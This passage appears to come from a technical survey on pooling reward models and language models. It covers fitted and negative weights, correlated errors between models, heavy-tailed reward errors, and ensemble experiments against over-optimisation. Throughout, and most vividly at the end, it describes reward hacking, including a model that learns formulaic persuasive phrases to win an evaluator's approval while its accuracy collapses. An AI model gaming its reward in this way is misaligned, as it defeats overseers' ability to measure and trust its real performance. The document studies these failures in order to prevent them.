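It also depends on keeping the reference fixed. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies language models that train in rounds, where each model's reference is the geometric mean of its neighbours' latest versions. In its theory, the group eventually concentrates on the response with the highest weighted average reward, because each round starts where the last one ended. If a developer trained on the average of the five reward models and replaced the reference with the new policy after every round, the factor of e^4 would become e^20 after five rounds.

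### Fitting the weights to checked answers

So far, the operator has set the weights by judgement. An operator who can check some outputs against the gold reward can instead choose weights that would have worked well on those outputs.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, fit a single number that controls how strongly a system follows one reward model. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gold reward has at most one turning point as this strength increases, so a simple search can find the best value. In one test, they made the reward model misleading only for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the fitted strength gave roughly 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-K sampling. If following a reward model always lowers the gold reward, their method gives it a weight of zero and returns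 the reference model.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, whose model of correlated errors appeared earlier, extend this approach to a whole pool. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, gives an output a probability proportional to

exp( w_1 × s_1(x) + … + w_m × s_m(x) )

where s_i is the log probability from a language model or the score from a reward model. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and need not sum to one. The method fits them in the following steps:

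1. Take a set of questions with known answers and have one of the language models, the reference model, write several candidate answers to each.
2. Score every candidate with every member, and check whether it is correct.
3. Starting with all weights at one, calculate the weighted sum of each candidate's scores. Subtract the reference model's own score, because that model has already influenced which candidates are available.
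4. Convert the results for each question into selection probabilities with a softmax, and calculate how often the pool would select a correct answer.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent to raise this figure, with an optional penalty on large weights, and repeat from step 3.

To answer a new question, the system draws new candidates and either samples one in proportion to its selection probability or takes the one with the highest weighted score.

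The weights also have a direct formula if the members' log-odds for the correct answer to a yes/no question are jointly normal, with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate weights are then proportional to Σ^(−1) × μ. The formula gives more weight to members that are usually right and less to members whose errors vary a lot or repeat those of others.

### How a negative weight can help

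A reward model that is reliably wrong contains information. If it answers only 20% of yes/no questions correctly, a negative weight reverses its answers and makes it right 80% of the time. With more options, it helps by ruling out an answer. Suppose a language model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and a reward model that is always wrong scores B highest. A large negative weight on the reward model removes B and raises A's probability to 0.8. A reward model that is right about as often as chance can't be used this way.

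Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested this with the vision-language model and artificial reward described earlier, using multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. When the reward was accurate, the pool relied on it almost entirely. As the reward became less accurate, pools with only non-negative weights gradually returned to the language model's own performance. Pools that could use negative weights did better than those with only non-negative weights once the reward's accuracy fell below 40%, roughly the accuracy of random guessing on these questions.

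A member can also get a negative weight without being misleading. Suppose a strong member's log-odds for the correct answer average 1 and a weak member's average 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance formula gives weights in the ratio 0.84 to −0.60. Most of the variation in the weak member's answers is error that the strong member shares, so subtracting it removes more error than information. Subtraction can remove shared error that averaging leaves in, provided the members share the error more than they share the useful signal. In this example, the strong member alone is right 84% of the time, equal weights give 74%, and the fitted weights give 92%.

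### What negative weights give up

The minimum-KL property loses its meaning when some weights are negative. *Information from coincidences* proves a version of the identity for arbitrary real exponents, but keeps the interpretation as a logarithmic opinion pool for non-negative weights that sum to one. With weights of 2 and −1, for example, the pool minimises

2 × KL(Q||P_1) − KL(Q||P_2)

which rewards distance from P_2. The result is no longer a compromise between the members.

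If the weights sum to some other number s, the pool minimises the weighted sum of divergences plus (s − 1) times the entropy of Q. When s is more than one, the entropy term favours concentrated distributions, which is why the pool is called "sharpened".

A negative weight also reverses the veto. Suppose P_1 gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 each, and P_2 gives them 0.001 and 0.999. With weights of 2 and −1, the pool gives the first outcome a probability of 0.999. A member with a negative weight could therefore promote any outcome by giving it a probability near zero.

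*Information from coincidences* treats contrastive decoding, a method for generating text from the difference between two language models, as logarithmic pooling with weights of 1 and −1. If the first model gives a word a probability of 0.0001 and the second gives it 0.0000001, the ratio is 1,000. A sensible word with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 has a ratio of only 1.7. Unless another rule excludes the first word, the method will favor it even though both models give it a very low probability.

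A negative weight on a reference model has a milder interpretation, as a weaker penalty for departing from that model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that giving a trained policy a weight of λ and its reference model a weight of 1 − λ produces the optimal policy for a penalty of β/λ. A λ of 0.5 doubles the penalty, while a λ of 10 divides it by ten and gives the reference model a weight of −9. In their example, a user asks how to make a fake credit card. The reference model explains how, the trained model refuses, and the text begins to lose coherence when λ reaches 10. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) builds subtraction into training by combining a separate positive policy for each reward with one shared negative policy.

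### Results on mathematics problems

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also pooled four language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers to each problem, and all four scored them by average log probability per token. Without this averaging, scores would depend heavily on length, because the log probability of a text falls as the text gets longer. They fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

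| Model writing the candidates | Model alone | All weights equal to 1 | Fitted weights, sampling | Fitted weights, highest score | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Fitting the weights helped considerably compared with fixing them at one, except when Phi-3.5 wrote the candidates. But much of the gain seems to come from giving the most weight to Phi-3.5, which was the best judge. When Gemma-3 wrote the candidates, the fitted weight was 33.9 for Phi-3.5, 10.2 for Qwen3, 2.6 for Qwen2 and almost zero for Gemma-3 itself. Taking the candidate with the highest fitted score gained 3.4 percentage points over the best simple rule, which picks the candidate with the highest score from a single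 member or the highest unweighted sum, whichever worked best. Someone with access to all four models would do better still to let Phi-3.5 write the answers, since it is right 81.5% of the time on its own.

The covariance formula was less reliable than gradient ascent. It gave 76.2% when Qwen3 generated the candidates, close to the result with the fitted weights, but only 43.4% with Gemma-3, no better than Gemma-3 alone. Some combinations of the members' scores hardly varied in the Gemma-3 data, and inverting the covariance matrix magnifies small estimation errors in them.

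None of the four models in the GSM8K experiment was faulty or dishonest, so it tests how well the method handles models of unequal quality. The ScienceQA experiment included a bad model, but that model's error rate was the same on the fitting questions as on the test questions.

### What 200 checked examples can miss

Fitting the weights is the first method considered here that uses outside evidence to distinguish a faulty member from a sound one, but that evidence covers only the kinds of output the operator has checked. If a member fails on one question in a thousand, a random sample of 200 questions has an 82% chance of including no failures. When a sample of that size includes no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

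Checking many candidates per question helps with common errors but not with very rare ones. If 200 candidates are checked for each of 200 questions, an output that the reference model writes once in a million times has only a 4% chance of appearing among the 40,000. If the system keeps drawing 200 candidates per question from the same model, this output will appear for about one question in 5,000. But if a developer trains the model on the fitted score, and the output has an unearned advantage of 20 points, the trained model will write it almost every time.

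Large fitted weights make such an advantage easier to get. With Phi-3.5's weight of 33.9, an error of 0.6 in its average log probability per token adds 20 points to the weighted score. The weight suited the candidates that Gemma-3 wrote, which Phi-3.5 judged well. It may not suit texts that neither model would normally write, and training on the score moves the model being trained towards whichever of those texts Phi-3.5 overrates. Hamidieh and colleagues similarly warn that their own fitted pools may fail if training finds a rare exploit outside the calibration samples.

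## What search exploits in an averaged reward

The possible gain from searching for outputs that an average of reward models overrates depends on how closely the models' errors are related and how extreme those errors can be. The same is true for a logarithmic pool of the policies trained on the individual models, because averaging scores in KL-penalised training amounts to logarithmic pooling.

### Shared errors and disagreement

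Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that member j gives to output x as

score_j(x) = q(x) + b_j + e_j(x)

where q is the gold reward, b_j is a constant for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies from output to output. The errors average zero over the outputs that the system would sample. The constant cannot change which output wins, but the errors can.

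Suppose there are J members, each member's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

σ² × ( 1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ )

Adding members shrinks the first term towards zero, while the second grows towards ρ. J correlated members therefore reduce the variance only as much as J/(1 + (J−1)ρ) independent ones would. This figure is called the effective number of judges. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent members, and adding more can't raise that figure above two.

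The rest of the error shows up as disagreement, which Afrin and Shihab define as the variance of the members' scores for an output around their mean. If the constants b_j are the same for all members, the expected disagreement is σ² × (1 − 1/J) × (1 − ρ). Adding this to the variance of the average error gives σ². Averaging therefore removes only the part of the error that makes members disagree.

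High disagreement can be a good sign, because independent errors partly cancel in the average. With σ² = 1, five members with independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and their average has an error variance of 0.2. If the five members are identical, they never disagree, but the error variance of their average is 1. An operator who treated disagreement as a measure of danger would wrongly choose the identical members.

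### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot show how large their shared error is. Adding any function h(x) that averages zero over the sampled outputs to the gold reward, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves every score unchanged because the two changes cancel. For example, if all the members score long answers highly, long answers may be better or every member may overrate them, and the scores fit both explanations equally well.

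Therefore, no statistic calculated from the scores, including disagreement and the pool's normalising constant c, can separate the two cases. To tell them apart, the operator needs outside evidence, such as checked answers, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

A stronger reward model can also mislead an operator who uses it in place of the gold reward. When the operator subtracts its scores from each member's, its own errors appear in every difference and look like an error that the members share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average error had a true variance of 0.625, but comparing the members with one noisy model gave an estimate of 1.63. Comparing them with two such models and taking the covariance between the two sets of differences gave 0.62. This correction works only if the two comparison models' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors.

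### How much a best-of-K search can gain

To bound the damage, Afrin and Shihab assume that the members' errors are jointly sub-Gaussian. For the average error e, this means that some number v satisfies

average of exp(λ × e) ≤ exp(λ² × v / 2), for every λ

A normal error with variance v meets this condition exactly, and other errors meet it if their tails are no heavier. For a best-of-K search and any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the K separate exponentials. The expected largest error is therefore at most (log K)/λ + λ × v/2. The best choice of λ gives

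expected largest error ≤ √(2 × v × log K)

The chosen output's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates. Leaving aside the constant for the prompt, the average therefore overstates the chosen output's quality, in expectation, by no more than the expected largest error. The chosen output's gold reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. The proof doesn't require the candidates to be independent.

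With normal errors, σ² = 1 and K = 1,000, the bound on overstatement is 3.7 points for one member and 2.9 points for five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An unlimited number of such members would lower it only to 2.6. If the search grows to a million candidates, the bound for five members rises to 4.1, higher than the 3.7 for one member and a thousand candidates.

Afrin and Shihab checked these bounds by simulating 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, with 50,000 prompts each. The expected largest error reached up to 79% of its bound and the overstatement up to 56%, but the loss of gold reward never exceeded 12% of its bound. In their simulation, the gold reward and the errors are independent and normal with variance 1, so the expected results can also be calculated directly. The table gives them for K = 32.

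| Reward used for the search | Gold reward of the chosen output | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Five members, independent errors | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| Gold reward itself | 2.07 | 0 |

Going from one member to five correlated ones cuts the score's overstatement of the gold reward by a third but raises the gold reward itself by only 12%. A drop in overstatement is therefore weak evidence of an equally large improvement in the outputs.

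The assumption about tails matters most for a member with rare, large errors. In the earlier example of two reward models, one overrates one output in a thousand by 10 points. The resulting error in the averaged reward has a variance of only 0.025. Using that variance as v gives a bound of 0.59 points for K = 1,000, but the largest error among 1,000 candidates averages about 3.2 points. The inequality still holds for the correct v, which must be at least 0.72, nearly 30 times the variance. An operator who measures the variance and assumes normal tails would badly underestimate the errors the search can find.

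Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that choose each new candidate based on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred on zero and sub-Gaussian given the search history. Training can easily break this condition by moving the policy towards overrated outputs.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels drawn from five small reward models: three versions of a DeBERTa model, one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. For each of 200 test prompts, a search picked the response with the highest average panel score out of 32. They measured errors against a separate reward model based on Llama and repeated the test with two language models writing the responses.

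Panels of four, with members from all three families, had an effective size of only about 1.5. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because this calculation counts the Llama model's own errors as shared error. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the panels reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

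A second test avoided that difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. The model that wrote the candidate answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt. At least one of its 32 candidates was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems. The average of all five reward models picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than the individual reward models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the other ways of combining scores, including taking the lowest score or weighting models by their error covariance, was clearly better than the plain average. With so few problems, the test could have missed a modest difference.

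For scores with a known range, Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that doesn't assume sub-Gaussian errors but requires estimating the error variance from pairs of outputs. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, far larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017. As a result, the guarantee was no tighter than the known range of the scores in all 855 cases they tried. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

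### When averaging approaches the gold reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for averaging in KL-penalised training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). As the number of reward models n grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

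The proof first shows that the loss in gold reward is at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the averaged reward and the gold reward, measured over the reference model's outputs. It then shows that averaging n reward models divides the expected squared difference by n. The reward models' errors are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms in the squared average error are zero in expectation.

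The crucial assumption is that the gold reward is the mean of the distribution from which the reward models are drawn, which means the members have no shared error. Under that assumption ρ is zero, and the bound on best-of-K overstatement also falls in proportion to 1/√J, so the two results agree. They differ when the members share an error s(x). The average then approaches q(x) + s(x), so training still rewards the shared error, however many members there are.

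Monteiro Paes and colleagues give "different reward training runs" as an example of how the reward models might vary. Runs that differ only in their random seed usually use the same preference data, so averaging them removes the effect of the seed but keeps any bias in the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work.

Another of their examples shows how a bias can arise even when every label is correct. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 5 points to the reward of every helpful answer would change none of these comparisons, so the data cannot determine how the two groups should rank against each other. But the shift can change which output wins, because it applies only to the helpful answers. Every reward model trained on the data lacks the same information, and if a common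 starting model leads them all to make the same error, their average will have it too.

Even without a shared error, the guarantee is weak when the KL penalty is small. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the constant in the first part of the proof can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β. With B = 1, this is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The actual loss may be far smaller, but when β is 0.1 the theorem would not guarantee that for any realistic number of reward models.

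### When a KL penalty cannot contain an error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent exploitation of heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no gain in the gold reward.

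They construct such a policy by raising the probability of errors above a high threshold t to c/t, for some fixed c. Outputs with these errors add at least about c points to the average score. As t rises, the policy produces them less often, and the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 15 points of reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point gain would need a divergence of about 113. The gold reward barely changes under the first two policies because they behave like the reference model on nearly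 all outputs.

Averaging offers little protection against one heavy-tailed member. If five members are weighted equally and the other four are accurate, a 15-point gain requires outputs on which the faulty member errs by more than 5,000 points, compared with 1,000 if it were used alone. Errors above 5,000 are 125 times rarer, but KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that factor, so the required divergence rises only from 0.15 to 0.20. Kwa and colleagues note that when a sum of independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, one extreme value is the most likely cause. Search can therefore mainly exploit one member's errors even if several members have heavy tails.

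The formula for the optimal policy also gives no valid probability distribution, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model is infinite. The faulty member then has no optimal policy to include in a logarithmic pool. Averaging its score with others does not fix this unless the other members give the same outputs extremely low scores.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the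 average reward by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might find worse errors, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

Kwa and colleagues also caution that training might not find these policies, since other policies can score just as well. Bounding the reward prevents the problem, and the log-sigmoid transformation described earlier bounds it from above. But a bound can introduce its own error. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

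### Replacing the KL penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to this result by changing the measure of distance. They consider errors whose probability of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 gives normal tails and θ below 1 gives heavy tails. The largest of K errors can grow as (log K)^(1/θ). Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 multiplies (log K)^(1/θ) by 1.4 for normal tails and by 4 for θ = 0.5.

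Instead of KL divergence, they limit the Rényi divergence of order α, which is

log( average under P of (Q/P)^α ) / (α − 1)

where Q is the new policy, P is the reference model and α is greater than 1. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even an enormous increase in a rare output's probability costs little if the output remains uncommon. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and penalises the same increase much more. For the policy that uses errors above 1,000, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5. For the one that uses errors above a million, it is 18.4, although the KL divergence had fallen almost to zero.

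By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with order-2 Rényi divergence D can raise the average error by at most √(exp(D) − 1) times the error's standard deviation. With the 1/x³ tail and D limited to 1, this bound is 1.14 points. Averaging the faulty member with four accurate ones divides the standard deviation by five, so the bound falls to 0.23. Averaging therefore limits exploitation under a Rényi limit, a benefit that was lost under a KL penalty.

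Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for their whole family of tails. In experiments with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on individual tokens, they found that higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. But under a Rényi penalty, the optimal policy is no longer the reference model times exp(r/β), so averaging scores no longer gives the logarithmic pool.

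### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold reward eventually fell. Since open reward models appear to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues think the gold reward probably fell because errors depend on quality.

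Such errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of −1. The reward model's errors are normally distributed and average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. Picking the higher-scoring of two outputs raises the average gold reward from 0 to 0.33. But with 1,000 outputs, the highest score is about 5 in the bad group and 2.5 in the good group, so the search almost always picks a bad output.

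Averaging can delay this decline. With five members whose errors are independent, the top scores in the two groups are about equal at K = 1,000, and the search picks a bad output about half the time. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, it still picks a bad output almost every time.

### How similar are different models' errors?

Developers often try to reduce correlation by combining models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13%.

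Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that their errors are independent.

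Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of the models' confidence. They calculated the probability that answers sampled from two models would match, then compared it with the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

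Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. If that trend continues, replacing a panel's members with more accurate models will reduce each member's errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A search scored by such judges would favour answers containing mistakes that the judges also make.

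*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models alone would not explain the vote's poor result, since a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

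These figures come from exam questions, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula for averaged rewards, because errors may be more or less correlated on the unusual outputs that a search finds. Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models fail together. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof of this by Chen. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and every pair has uncorrelated errors, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

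## Experiments with reward-model ensembles

When training on an averaged reward fails, it may have found outputs that one ensemble member overrates, or outputs that all of them overrate. Only the first case is exploitation through a single model. Comparing training on the mean, median and minimum of the same scores helps to distinguish the two. With five members, one very high score is enough to raise the mean, but the median is high only if at least three members give high scores, and the minimum only if all five do. So if training on the mean fails but training on the minimum succeeds, at least one member was still giving the bad outputs low scores. If training on the median also fails, most members were wrong.

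### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of outputs, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at least that often. All five models learned from the same flipped labels, so the noise was not specific to any one of them.

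They combined the members' scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement. The mean corresponds to the logarithmic pool when training includes a KL penalty.

The variance penalty limits how much one member can raise the combined score. Suppose four members agree on an output's score and the fifth overrates it by d points. The mean rises by 0.2 × d and the variance by 0.16 × d². With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-K sampling, the penalised score changes by 0.2 × d − 0.08 × d². This change is at most 0.125 points and is negative when d is above 2.5. The penalty does not protect against a member that underrates a good output. If the fifth member's score is 5 points too low, the mean falls by 1 point, the penalised score by 3 and the minimum by 5.

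In best-of-K sampling with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules raised the final gold reward over that of the average single member, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the penalised score did not in either case.

Coste and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised score reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it under both rules, while with a single reward model it took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. With noisy labels, the mean performed best at a coefficient of 0.1. In theory, a coefficient of 0.01 gives the mean little protection, because at the exact optimum a one-point error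 by one of five members would multiply an output's odds by e^20. However, 3,000 training steps may stop well short of that optimum.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed during PPO. During training on the mean, the variance of the members' scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. During training on the penalised score with noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. They take this as a hint that training on the mean exploits whichever member overrates an output.

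The minimum's success supports part of this reading, since some member must usually have given the bad outputs low scores. But neither result shows that only one member overrated them. The variance is 0.64 whether one member overrates an output by 2 points or two members overrate it by 1.63 points each. The small increase under the penalised score is also weak evidence, because that score directly rewards low variance.

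### Different pretraining and shared mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?* whether more varied members improve an ensemble. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. An ensemble could therefore combine five models with different pretraining or five that differed only in fine-tuning.

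The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about outputs selected by a search. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries. It scored its picks 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for summaries chosen at random. Models with the same pretraining scored the picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. The apparent gain therefore shrank by about a quarter when models with different pretraining did the scoring, and by less than half as much when models with the same pretraining did. Averaging over different pretraining runs can reduce this part of the error, because it is specific to individual models or their pretraining.

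Adding the same offset to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not matter under the mean, but it can under the median or minimum. For example, a member that always scored 100 points below the others would determine every minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model scored the selected output above one from the starting model. The search chose each output from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

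| Task, member size and pretraining | Single | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million, different | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 3 billion, same | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Summaries, 3 billion, different | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion, same | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
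| Dialogue, 3 billion, different | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

The choice of rule mattered little, and the mean was usually best. If one member's extreme scores had often decided the outcome, the median should have done clearly better. But this search was much weaker than Coste and colleagues' search, so it may not have reached the outputs on which single members fail badly. Choosing from 64 outputs produces a KL divergence from the reference model of at most about 3.2, compared with 8.4 for 12,500 outputs.

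Reinforcement learning went further. The next table shows results for helpful dialogue with the smallest reward models, given as average scores from the larger reward model. The KL penalty weakens from left to right.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Median, same pretraining | 1.49 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
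| Mean, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Median, different pretraining | 1.54 | 1.66 | 1.17 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Pretraining the members differently helped a great deal, but every ensemble lost quality when the penalty fell from 0.05 to 0.025. The median lost about as much as the mean. An output can score highly on the median only if at least three of the five members rate it highly, so errors by most of the members were enough to cause the loss. The mean may also have suffered from errors by single members, but there is little sign of them in these numbers. The largest reward models showed no such decline on this task, even at weaker penalties.

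The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may have missed some of their shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare outputs.

They also looked for habits that training had exaggerated. In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after training the share was roughly 50% for three of the five single-member policies and for the policy trained on the ensemble mean. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whichever member was used. Neither the lists nor the missing numbers resulted from one model controlling the average, since most members produced the first habit and all of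 them produced the second.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the members' parameters and use the resulting network as a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member. Because a neural network's score is not a linear function of its parameters, the averaged network's score differs from the average of the members' scores, and training on it does not produce the logarithmic pool of their policies.

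In a simplified model, they show why averaging parameters could weaken errors that only one member makes. Each member learns to detect some features of a text and to give them weight in the score. If one member in five learns a misleading feature, averaging the scores leaves that feature with 1/5 of its original influence. Averaging parameters divides both the detection and the weight by five, leaving 1/25. A feature that every member has learned keeps its full influence under either method. But both methods reduce one member's error only by a fixed factor, so a large enough error would still distort the final score.

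The experiments trained policies to write summaries and measured quality with a larger reward model. Ramé and colleagues averaged the parameters of two, six or ten members, but averaged the scores of only two to limit computing costs. The policy trained on two members' averaged scores began to over-optimise early and reached a lower peak than the policy trained on two members' averaged parameters. Averaging the parameters of ten members instead of six delayed the decline further but didn't raise the peak. In a direct comparison, a policy trained on six members' averaged parameters beat one trained on the best single member 79.4% of the time. Ramé and colleagues didn't compare it with a policy trained on six members' averaged scores.

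In another test, Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels. Averaging the members' parameters reproduced fewer flipped labels than averaging their scores, and predicted preferences slightly better on new kinds of summaries. As in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the flipped labels affected more than one member.

Parameter averaging works only if the members start from the same pretrained model, so it can't use the varied pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It also probably keeps any error that all the members share, such as judging a summary by its length.

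### Averaging four models' answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, came closest to testing a logarithmic pool of judges directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the GSM8K mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

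At first the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic text designed to win agreement, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but the late collapse returned, with accuracy on GSM8K falling as the ensemble's reward continued to increase.

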